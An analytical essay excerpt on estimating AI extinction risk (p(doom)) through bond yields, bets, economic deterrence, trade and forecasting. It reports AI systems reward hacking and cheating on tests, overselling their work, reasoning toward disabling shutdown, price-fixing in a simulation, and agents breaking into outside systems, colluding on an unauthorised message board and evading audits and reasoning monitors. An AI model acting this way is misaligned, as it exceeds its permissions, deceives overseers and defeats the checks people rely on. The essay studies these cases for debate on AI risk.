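Basil Halperin, one of the test's inventors, disagrees with that reading. In March, when the rate was 2.75%, he said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He attributed most of the rise to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, though he thought heavy borrowing for data centres was probably contributing. In his view, rates still rule out any strong expectation of 30% growth soon, but it would be hard to tell from them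 whether investors expected 5% growth. They are compatible with economists' forecasts of about 2.5%.

Other observers disagree about the causes. Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, attributes September's jump to fear of inflation and a strong economic report. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) adds heavy corporate borrowing. Expected inflation can't be the only cause, since Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the rise in 10-year yields since late February was in real rates.

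Even the market's reaction to bad news about AI is hard to interpret. Yardeni thinks yields fell in mid-October because investors doubted the AI investment boom could last and so expected slower growth. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) says nervous investors were buying government bonds for safety as AI shares fell. But when AI shares fell again in early November, long-term yields barely moved. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) takes this as evidence that government deficits, not AI, have been pushing yields up.

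Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around 30 dates when leading companies released major AI models, from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. If investors expected AI to bring either a boom or extinction, faster progress should have raised yields. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

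In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) asked why the natural rate has risen. This is the real interest rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed, and most estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Around AI news, each of their four market-based estimates fell by a cumulative 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

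Taken literally, the rule implies that the average model release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither is a natural response to a better AI model.

A more plausible explanation is that the gains from AI are unequal. If AI enriches shareholders but threatens most people's wages, the people who lose out will save more, which can push safe interest rates down even during a boom. In Caleb Maresca's model, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

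Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more when they can't tell whether they will be rich or poor. The standard version of the rule accounts for this by subtracting $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2$ times the variance of growth. With $\gamma$ at 2 and a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the rate falls by two points, which would more than cancel the effect of a 10% chance of extinction over ten years. Disasters that leave people alive but poorer probably lower rates for the same reason, so a higher risk of global catastrophe could lower rates while a higher risk of extinction raised them.

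All this makes the interest-rate test much weaker than it looked in 2023. Very large changes in growth that benefited most people would probably still show up in interest rates, but deficits, inflation and ordinary caution could easily mask the effect of a moderate chance of extinction.

### Do investors think about extinction at all?

A market price can reflect the risk of extinction only if people with enough money to move the price have thought about that risk. The Anthropic researchers' warnings in September 2026 gave them a good opportunity to do so. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Sarma said "No" and added that the end of civilization wasn't really a question that came up in meetings.

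Some people in finance saw the warnings as good news for AI companies. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence suggested that if AI is so dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was far more worried about an expensive operational failure, like the faulty CrowdStrike software update that erased much of that company's market value. Others feared that the warnings would encourage the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, diluting the other shareholders.

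These are a few interviews, mostly about AI companies' shares, and bond traders may think differently. But if the interviews are typical, most investors have ignored the risk rather than studied it and judged it to be tiny, so their calm gives us little new evidence about p(doom).

Defenders of markets can reply that only a few well-informed traders need to notice a risk for prices to reflect it. After the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian worked out from a 461% jump in lithium producers' share prices that lithium was the secret ingredient. But markets can also react slowly. American shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China locked down Wuhan.

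Traders could also make money from the lithium discovery within months, which they can't do by predicting extinction. A trader who is sure that long-term rates should be three percentage points higher can bet against a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds, which would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose that far. If rates should be higher because a boom is coming, the trader will get rich when growth eventually proves them right, but if the reason is a sudden AI takeover, the bet may lose money every year until everyone dies.

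Chow and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but say it applies only to people who expect a very sudden takeover and also doubt that the market will correct itself beforehand. That is true, but people who expect a sudden takeover can trust markets in general and still doubt that markets will correct an error when nobody gets paid for spotting it.

The economists point out that borrowing avoids the problem, because the borrower can spend the money before any extinction. If humanity had a 50% chance of dying out next year, someone who took an interest-free loan of $10 would repay only $5 on average. At a more realistic risk of 1% a year, the advantage is only about 1% of the loan each year. Ordinary borrowers usually pay at least one percentage point more in interest than the government does, so even someone convinced of the risk has little reason to take out a large loan, and interest rates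 stay the same.

Some people who worry about AI have bet money on their views. The safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote publicly that he was, or had been, betting against 30-year government bonds. Anyone who made a similar bet against inflation-linked bonds at the end of 2022 and held it until September 2026 would have gained very roughly 27%, before the cost of holding it. This gain is weak evidence about AI, because the bet would have made just as much if government deficits had caused the whole rise in rates.

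### Betting on the end of the world

People can also bet directly on extinction if the pessimist is paid first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped humans off the surface of the Earth by 1 January 2030.

The bet is in effect a 13-year loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5%, which Yudkowsky won't have to repay if the world ends, so it doesn't imply a 50% chance of extinction, as it may seem to. If both men could otherwise borrow or lend at 2% after inflation, the terms favour Yudkowsky if the chance of extinction by 2030 is above about 35%, and Caplan if it is lower. At 3%, the threshold is 27%. Someone who normally borrows at 6% would gain by taking the $100 even if they were certain that humanity would survive.

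So a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried person who puts it at 20% should both take Caplan's side, and we can't tell them apart by the bet they choose. Larger stakes would show more conviction, but Caplan would then need to be sure that Yudkowsky could repay him in 2030 after spending the money on the assumption that the world would end first. Bets about smaller AI disasters are easier to settle because the winner will probably be alive to collect.

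## Could markets, laws and trade keep misaligned AI in check?

Markets might reduce the danger from AI even if market prices reveal little about it. Many economists think an AI doesn't have to share our goals to live peacefully with us, just as a plumber or a foreign government doesn't. Contracts, courts, competitors and profitable trade give people reasons not to harm one another, and they might restrain AIs too. People who fear misaligned AI reply that these restraints hold only while neither side can overpower the other.

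### From a bad score to a dangerous goal

The case for expecting misaligned AI starts with how companies train it. Nobody can write down everything they want from an AI, so developers train it on something they can measure. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls these measures proxies and gives the example of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that nobody intended. In one early case, an AI meant to race a virtual boat went round in circles collecting bonuses instead. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is similar to what economists call Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it.

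The problem is probably worst on hard tasks. Suppose an AI cheats on 1% of its attempts, and the cheat always passes the test. If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, about one in 80 successes is a cheat. If honest attempts succeed 1% of the time, about half of the successes are cheats, and training will strengthen cheating as much as real skill. Rogero, who works for a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, cites evidence that fits this pattern. Some models that behave well on standard tasks start cheating on harder versions. Asking models not to cheat doesn't reliably help. In a 2025 METR test, a model cheated 80% of the time both with and without the instruction "Please do not cheat."

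Most of today's misalignment is fairly mundane. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, all faults an employer would recognise.

The argument that sloppy work could grow into a threat to humanity depends on a second idea, which Nick Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and information, and an AI that has been switched off can achieve very few goals. So AIs with quite different goals might all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown. If an AI has a 90% chance of finishing its task when left running, and a 5% chance of being switched off first, its overall chance of success is 85.5%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90%, which gives the AI a reason to do it even if it doesn't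 fear death or dislike people.

But a modest penalty for tampering would outweigh a gain of only 4.5 percentage points. The argument is also weaker for short tasks, because a bank account would be little help to a translation program that will finish in ten minutes. It gets stronger as companies give AI agents longer and vaguer jobs, like running a business for several years. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the whole picture. It objects to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compares it to electricity and the internet.

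The last part of the argument is that an AI will become harder to correct as it becomes more capable. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) illustrates this with his pet rabbit, which accidentally bit his finger. A tiger making the same mistake would have killed him, which is why people mostly keep pets they can physically restrain. A very capable AI might also be hard to restrain, because it could notice when people are testing it, hide its mistakes, or talk its supervisors out of intervening.

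The evidence for this last part is mixed. Rogero reports that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but studies disagree about whether they cheat more often. Large dogs may also be a better comparison than tigers. They can kill people too, but thousands of years of breeding have made most of them safe to be around, and AI companies are at least trying to do something similar.

### Can we govern AI as we govern people?

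Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2009 that good laws matter more than shared values. People already live among strangers who don't love them, and they have little control over what their great-grandchildren will want. He expects AIs to need property rights and courts to deal with one another. If AIs robbed humans, they would weaken the rules that protect them from other AIs, just as workers who confiscated all pensions would have reason to worry about their own old age.

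Every employer faces a milder version of the misalignment problem. Shareholders want profits and managers may want an easy life, so companies use bonuses, audits and the threat of dismissal to align their interests more closely. Hanson points out that economic research on these conflicts doesn't generally find that cleverer workers do more damage. Patients, for example, usually benefit from hiring surgeons who know far more than they do.

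The standard rule of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that misconduct doesn't pay if

$$qS > G$$

where $G$ is the gain from misconduct, $S$ is the penalty and $q$ is the probability of getting caught. If an accountant could steal $1,000 and auditors catch one thief in ten, any penalty above $10,000 should be enough. With a penalty of more than $100,000, the auditors would need to catch only one thief in a hundred, but many accountants couldn't pay it.

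AI may be easier to deter in this respect. The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, note that the company training an AI writes the penalty into the AI's objective, and can make it far larger than any fine a person could pay. Even very rare checks would then be enough, provided the AI can't destroy the evidence or learn in advance when the checks will happen. If it can erase all the evidence, $q$ is zero and no penalty is large enough. More auditing can also mean the remaining violations are better hidden. Gans and Holden say deterrence must then come from making concealment harder or from reducing $G$, for example by giving the AI credit for stopping.

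A more basic objection is that the people in these theories are about equally capable. In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed research on employers and their agents and found that it rarely considered agents far more capable than their supervisors. A surgeon knows more than the patient, but other surgeons can testify in court, and the police can overpower any surgeon.

Armies are perhaps a better comparison, since they could overpower the governments that employ them. Most soldiers in most years still obey civilians, which is encouraging, but political scientists have counted more than 450 coup attempts since 1950, and about half of them succeeded. Officers who plan a coup also need soldiers to follow their orders and a living population to govern afterwards, whereas an AI that controlled its own robots and power stations would not need either.

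Laws can also restrain AI companies by making them pay for the harm they cause, but a company can't lose more than everything it owns. Suppose an AI disaster killed 800 million people and a court valued each life at $1 million, for total damages of $800 trillion. A company worth $2 trillion could pay only 0.25% of that, so its shareholders would have no financial reason to care about the rest.

In 2023 Hanson suggested a partial remedy that would require AI developers to carry insurance and pay extra damages for small accidents with features of a takeover, such as an AI deceiving its owner. This is a clever way to punish companies for near misses while they still have the money to pay, but it works only if near misses happen before an actual takeover.

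### Acemoglu and Gans on distorted intelligence

In autumn 2026, Daron Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and Joshua Gans, one of the economists who studied deterrence, answered each of them. Gans (2026) collected the discussion on 10 October in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Both men take AI's bad behaviour seriously but disagree about what to do about it.

*Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) argues that the problem is "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. AI companies train their models to score well on narrow measures such as user approval and test results, so the models learn to cheat, flatter and be overconfident as they gain impressive abilities. Acemoglu suspects that companies make this worse by retraining an entire general model for each new skill, because each round may distort its behaviour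 elsewhere. He sees no compelling evidence that AI will escape human control if companies train and monitor it better. He wants simpler measures that are harder to game, and models that work only in clearly defined fields, such as law.

Gans replied, correctly, that an AI can be superintelligent and distorted at the same time, which is what AI safety researchers have feared all along. Acemoglu's account of training is very close to the first part of the argument for misalignment. He differs from the safety researchers mainly in expecting the result to be brittle, a "house of cards" that is more likely to collapse as people demand more from it. That may turn out to be true, but an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same year that other OpenAI models were cheating on tests, so distortion hasn't yet stopped AI from becoming more capable.

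Gans also objects to restricting public access to AI. If governments and companies had done this from the start, he says, most people would never have used AI, and only a few organisations could have experimented with it. He would rather deal with problems after they appear. He is optimistic because people have already learned to cope with one another's distortions, and he thinks they can do the same with AI.

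Many examples support him. Wells Fargo, an American bank, set its staff aggressive sales targets, and they reward-hacked those targets by opening up to 3.5 million accounts without the customers' permission. Journalists and regulators found out, the bank paid billions of dollars in penalties, and it is still in business.

The Wells Fargo scandal took years to come to light, though, and customers could get their money back. Gans's approach suits reversible mistakes like that, while Acemoglu's suits irreversible ones. A policy could combine the two by letting people experiment freely with AI for accounting or teaching while keeping it well away from virus design. A distorted AI may also be harder to manage than a distorted person because a company can run thousands of copies at once, all with the same fault.

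Acemoglu also asks whose goals an AI should serve, a problem that better training wouldn't solve. The leaders of AI companies have become extremely rich and powerful, and their interests differ from those of American workers or people in poor countries. Gans largely agrees, since some human always chooses what a model learns to maximise. An AI could therefore be perfectly aligned with its makers and still do great harm to everyone else. Acemoglu thinks democratic institutions should decide AI's direction, and he is unconvinced by much of the case for leaving it to experts and competition between companies.

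### Would rival AIs protect us?

Competition might restrain the AIs themselves. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, early 2026), Noah Smith observes that no AI company seems to have had a monopoly, even briefly. If the AI that writes software for the world's tractors and harvesters turned against people, people could probably use a different AI to repair the damage. Smith accepts that this would fail if all the AIs colluded, or if the rogue one locked everyone else out.

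Rival AIs provide less safety if they are likely to fail together. Suppose there are five powerful AIs, and each has a 10% chance of turning on humanity. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. If similar data and training gave them all the same flaws, it could be as high as 10%.

There is some evidence that bad behaviour spreads between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% of them cheated. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated.

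The habit also carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record, 70% of those who had earlier seen cheating succeed did it again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These agents were teammates, and rivals with opposing goals might be quicker to expose one another. But rivals can sometimes profit more by cooperating against a third party. Competing companies do this when they fix prices, which removes the protection that competition gives their customers. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing in a simulated business test and found justifications for it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

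A balance of power among AIs might keep any one of them from taking over but do very little to protect humans. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, and each wanted to stop the others from growing too strong, so they divided Poland among themselves.

### Would AI trade with us?

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything, an idea economists call comparative advantage. In December 2025 Smith said people could keep plentiful, well-paid jobs alongside vastly superhuman AI, and the podcaster Liron Shapira disagreed. Ricardo's idea also bears on extinction, because an AI that profits from trading with people has a reason not to kill them.

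Imagine an AI and a person who can both write reports and repair machines.

| Output per hour | Reports | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an AI is a hundred times better than a person at writing reports and ten times better at repairs. The AI could write ten reports in the time it takes to do one repair, whereas the person could write only one in the time they take. If the AI gives the person five reports for each repair, it ends up with five more reports than if it had done the repair itself, and the person gets five times as many as they could have written in the time the repair took. Both gain as long as the AI's time is scarce, which it will be while chips and electricity are scarce.

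Comparative advantage guarantees a wage at which both sides gain from trade, but the person may not be able to live on it. Suppose a person can do eight repairs in an eight-hour day, and the AI could do them in 48 minutes. The AI could write 80 reports in that time, so it would never pay more than 80 reports for the person's day of work. The person also needs food, housing and energy. If the land and power that keep them alive for a day could instead run the AI for two hours, those resources are worth 200 reports to the AI, and a person earning at most 80 can't outbid it.

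Better AI makes the problem worse. If the AI became twice as fast at both jobs, it could do the day's repairs in 24 minutes. People could then survive on their wages only if they needed fewer resources than the AI uses in 24 minutes.

Something like this happened to horses. The United States had around 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and only about 3 million by 1960. Farmers might still have used them at a low enough price, but the animals' work no longer covered the cost of their feed. The number of horses later recovered to several million, largely because people enjoy riding them. Humans could hope for a similar recovery only if AI were fond of us, in which case we would survive because of alignment, not trade.

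Humans have a great advantage over horses because they own things. A person who owns the land in the example could rent it to the AI for up to 200 reports a day, and might live very well without working. Governments could also reserve some land and energy for human use. People's safety would then depend on whether AI respected their property and governments, which brings back the question of power.

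Suppose the AI produces 1,000 reports a day on its own hardware and hiring the person raises that to 1,040. It could produce 1,200 by seizing the person's land, but it would lose everything if the attempt failed. An AI that cared only about the number of reports should keep trading unless its chance of winning were above about 87%, because $0.87 \times 1{,}200$ is about 1,040. So trade and law can restrain even a completely selfish AI, but only until it is confident of winning a fight.

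Smith accepts that an AI could eventually reproduce without human help if it controlled mining, chip factories and robot factories. He compares what might follow to the European conquest of Native Americans. Europeans traded with Native Americans for furs for generations, but settlers still took most of the land.

Smith nevertheless expects an AI that advanced to understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term strategy than genocide, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. This part of his case is weak. Rich countries gain little from conquest partly because so much modern wealth consists of the skills of living people, which an invader can't easily seize. If AI did nearly all the work, wealth would mostly consist of land, energy and machines, which are much easier to seize.

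### Why Noah Smith changed his mind

Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, wrote that he was not very afraid of superintelligent AI destroying humanity. Within a couple of months, he had gone from giving extinction a 0.1% chance to giving the broader event of extinction or collapse about a 10% chance. His tone had also darkened, which he attributed partly to being in a bad mood because his rabbit was ill.

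Smith had become more worried because he realised that AI could become very powerful and work unsupervised for long periods while still doing exactly what its user told it to. He was no more worried about superintelligence itself, which he still thinks would have very little reason to kill us. He told Shapira that AI would go from chatbot to genie to god, and that "a genie is more dangerous than a god." His main fear is that someone will remove an AI agent's safeguards and order it to create and release deadly viruses. His second is that an AI will misunderstand an instruction and do something similar by accident.

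None of the economists' restraints works well against Smith's genie. Someone who wants everyone to die, including himself, doesn't fear prison or care about profits from trade. An AI that faithfully obeys him only makes the attack easier. Rival AIs might help detect a virus or design a vaccine, but they would need to act before an infection with no early symptoms spread around the world.

Smith also thinks markets may remove existing safeguards. Fully automated biology laboratories will probably be faster and cheaper than ones where people check each step, so competition will lead laboratories to remove the human checks. He sees a similar danger in farming, where people could starve if AI writes the software for farm machinery and human programmers lose the skill to fix it when it fails. He cites a trial by Anthropic in which software developers who used AI help to learn a new programming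 tool scored 17% lower in a quiz on it than those who coded by hand.

Smith isn't a biologist, and he says he would lower his estimate given good evidence that such viruses are very hard to make. He also expects some survivors, so his scenario is a much better argument for taking collapse seriously than for expecting extinction.

### Early warnings or failed restraints?

In the same interview, Smith said that reports of AI agents going off course reassured him, because an agent that disobeys its user is a less reliable weapon. He compared such an agent to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who didn't treat a false alarm as an attack. He also said that small incidents frighten people into acting before a large one happens. American authorities, for example, started to watch sales of explosive fertiliser only after someone had used it in a bombing. Much bigger AI incidents occurred a few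 months after the interview.

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's tests of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating why. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack.

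Gans and Holden draw an uncomfortable lesson for the theory of deterrence, because expecting an audit made much of the agents' behaviour worse. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They expected OpenAI to check how they had got them, so they kept attacking other systems to find ways to defeat the check, although OpenAI's grader didn't perform one.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside systems during similar tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the task. One model stopped its attack when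 it realised the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the situation.

These incidents are good evidence for the first part of the argument for misalignment, because the agents pursued a score in ways that nobody wanted. They are also small examples of the second part, since agents gained access to more systems as a means to an end. But Anthropic's findings don't suggest that its models had a goal of keeping any power after the test. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are switched on.

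Optimists can point out that the damage was tiny compared with a global catastrophe, and that outside investigators then got access and Anthropic added tests for this kind of behaviour. When the company recreated one part of the problem in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the worst offender, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still alarmingly high. Acemoglu notes that the heads of the leading AI companies have also joined calls to develop the technology at a more deliberate pace.

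How the companies found out is less reassuring. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its four incidents happened in January, and the company didn't discover it until August. An automated monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious case, because it accepted the model's explanations that nothing real was at stake. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been misusing one of its internal systems for more than two months before a crash in early July revealed it. OpenAI fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to use the same system to communicate.

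So the warnings came long before anything like extinction, but they came because several restraints had failed at once. Hanson's insurance scheme and Gans's plan to fix problems as they appear both need people to discover such failures promptly. To look for failures it had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which the company had Claude review more closely. The search found no other cases as serious as the four the company already knew about.

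## Can anyone justify a number, and why does debate not close the gap?

A p(doom) is useful only if people can foresee something about how advanced AI will turn out. Tyler Cowen thinks they can't. In a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he argued that when printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what they would lead to. Printing helped bring about the scientific revolution, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific long-run scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely.

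He also thinks arguing about AI makes people too gloomy. Anyone can describe destruction in a sentence, but it's hard to explain in advance how a complicated future society would hold together, so doom seems more likely the longer people argue.

Cowen concluded that America should go ahead with AI. He expected the long period of slow technological change to end anyway, and he thought AI might help with other existential risks. These reasons concern whether the risk is worth taking, and someone with a p(doom) of 20% could accept them.

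### Does ignorance make doom unlikely?

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders or long dead. Listing a hundred possibilities, only one of which is that they kill everyone, wouldn't make the risk 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and anyone could shrink the figure by thinking up more harmless ones.

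Alexander makes a similar mistake himself when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. If we apply that rule to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will take over but spare us" and "people will stay in charge", the probabilities add up to 150%. Ignorance alone doesn't justify a high number or a low one. Alexander's own estimate at the time was 33%, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot. He complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost anything from 1% to 33%.

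Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objected that extinction could come about in many ways, so it isn't a specific scenario. He expects AIs much more capable than people to end up controlling the future one way or another, and he thinks most of the goals they might have would lead to our extinction. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can easily predict the result without being able to predict the moves. If AI is like that, p(doom) could be high even if Cowen is right that nobody can foresee the details.

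But the comparison works only if the AI is playing against us, and companies train their AIs to be on our side. Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree about what to expect when nobody can foresee the details. Cowen expects history to continue, with some nasty surprises, while Mowshowitz expects people to lose control.

### Who has to prove what?

In April 2023 Cowen challenged people who worry about AI to publish their case properly. In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), he says he asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high, and concluded from its answer that there wasn't one. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He added that the lack of a paper didn't make the claims wrong.

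Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that safety researchers had written too few formal papers. In a comment that Cowen reposted on Marginal Revolution (2023), Ngo said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. But he didn't think a formal model would help much.

Economists have since built some formal models, and Ngo's doubt looks reasonable. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, for example, assumed a 15% chance of extinction in their model of interest rates, so the model can't be evidence for that figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* analyses the risk of extinction once superintelligent AI has arrived, as the newsletter Faster, Please! explains. Models like these can help us decide how much to worry about a 5% risk, but not whether the risk is 5%. They are still worth building because people have to state their assumptions to do so.

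Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. They argue that a democratic government shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets a much lower bar, arguing that research and precautions would be justified by even a 1% chance that within a decade we develop a technology we can't be confident of surviving.

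These are rules about how to act, so they don't settle what anyone should believe. A jury that is 80% sure a defendant is guilty should usually acquit, but the jurors should still think the defendant is probably guilty. So a sceptic can't justify a low p(doom) just by insisting that the other side has to prove its case.

### How the structure of an argument sets the number

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to calculate a p(doom) step by step, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). *Where's the foom?* lists it as one of three papers that people suggested in response to requests like Cowen's. Carlsmith broke the catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

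| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
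| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The result is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Reviewers who used their own probabilities for the same steps got results from far below 1% to more than 70%.

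Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can also make a danger look too small. Ten steps with a 70% chance each come to only 2.8%, and a sceptic can usually lower the figure by adding another step. The calculation is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which people easily forget. For example, if AIs had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would evidently be struggling to control them, which makes the next step more likely. Carlsmith's chain also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out others, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus.

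People who worry about AI can make the opposite argument by listing the conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. They say humanity must find a way to align very capable AI, every leading company must use it, nobody may steal an unsafe model, and the method must keep working as AI improves. If survival requires ten such conditions, and each has a 90% chance of holding, humanity has only a 35% chance of surviving.

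Suppose there are five safeguards, and each works 80% of the time, independently of the others. If any one is enough to save us, the chance of catastrophe is $0.2^5$, or 0.03%. If we need all five, it is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. Two people can therefore agree about how reliable each safeguard is and still have estimates of p(doom) that differ by a factor of about two thousand.

Each framing suits some dangers better than others. To kill everyone, a virus has to get past doctors, quarantines, vaccines and remote islands, so describing its path as a long chain of steps seems about right. Keeping control of ever more capable AI for centuries is different, because people have to succeed every time and a single failure might be enough to cause extinction.

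### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep these probabilities out of policy altogether. They contrast AI with asteroids. Scientists can make a decent estimate of the asteroid risk, though no human has seen a really big impact, because they have a kind of evidence that nobody has for AI. Thousands of small impacts show how quickly the frequency falls with size, and physics shows roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests.

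They also doubt that a good track record can help. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave an answer below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another. Under the first rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to round up.

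This is a strong case against treating a p(doom) as a measurement. But a government that does nothing is also acting as if the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and one reader asked how they could know that if the subject is so uncertain. We can sometimes know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how big the risk is, but they would have to defend their claim with the same kind of reasoning they distrust.

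Some decisions don't need a precise number. If we value each life at $1 million, a $10 billion precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth its cost at any p(doom) above about 0.001%, and nearly everyone in this debate puts the risk higher than that. A halt to AI that cost $100 trillion and removed the whole risk would be worthwhile only if p(doom) were above about 1.2%. That threshold falls between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament, so their disagreement affects whether the halt is worth its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

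Tim Harford's objection to p(doom) is more practical. He notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more rigorous by asking for precise predictions with deadlines and then waiting, but this method is little use for a prediction that everyone will die. Harford also tells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast couldn't have helped them much. Similarly, a government can't use a p(doom) of 10% to decide whether to spend its money on vaccines or on controlling AI agents.

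Timothy Gowers, who has tried to think the question through in public, described the debate in October 2026 as a series of layers, starting with the objections that come to mind first, followed by the standard replies and then the replies to those. He admits that until recently most of his own arguments against worrying came from the first layer. In January 2025, for example, he argued to Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Their three-hour recorded conversation was never released, and Gowers thinks this was probably because his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky.

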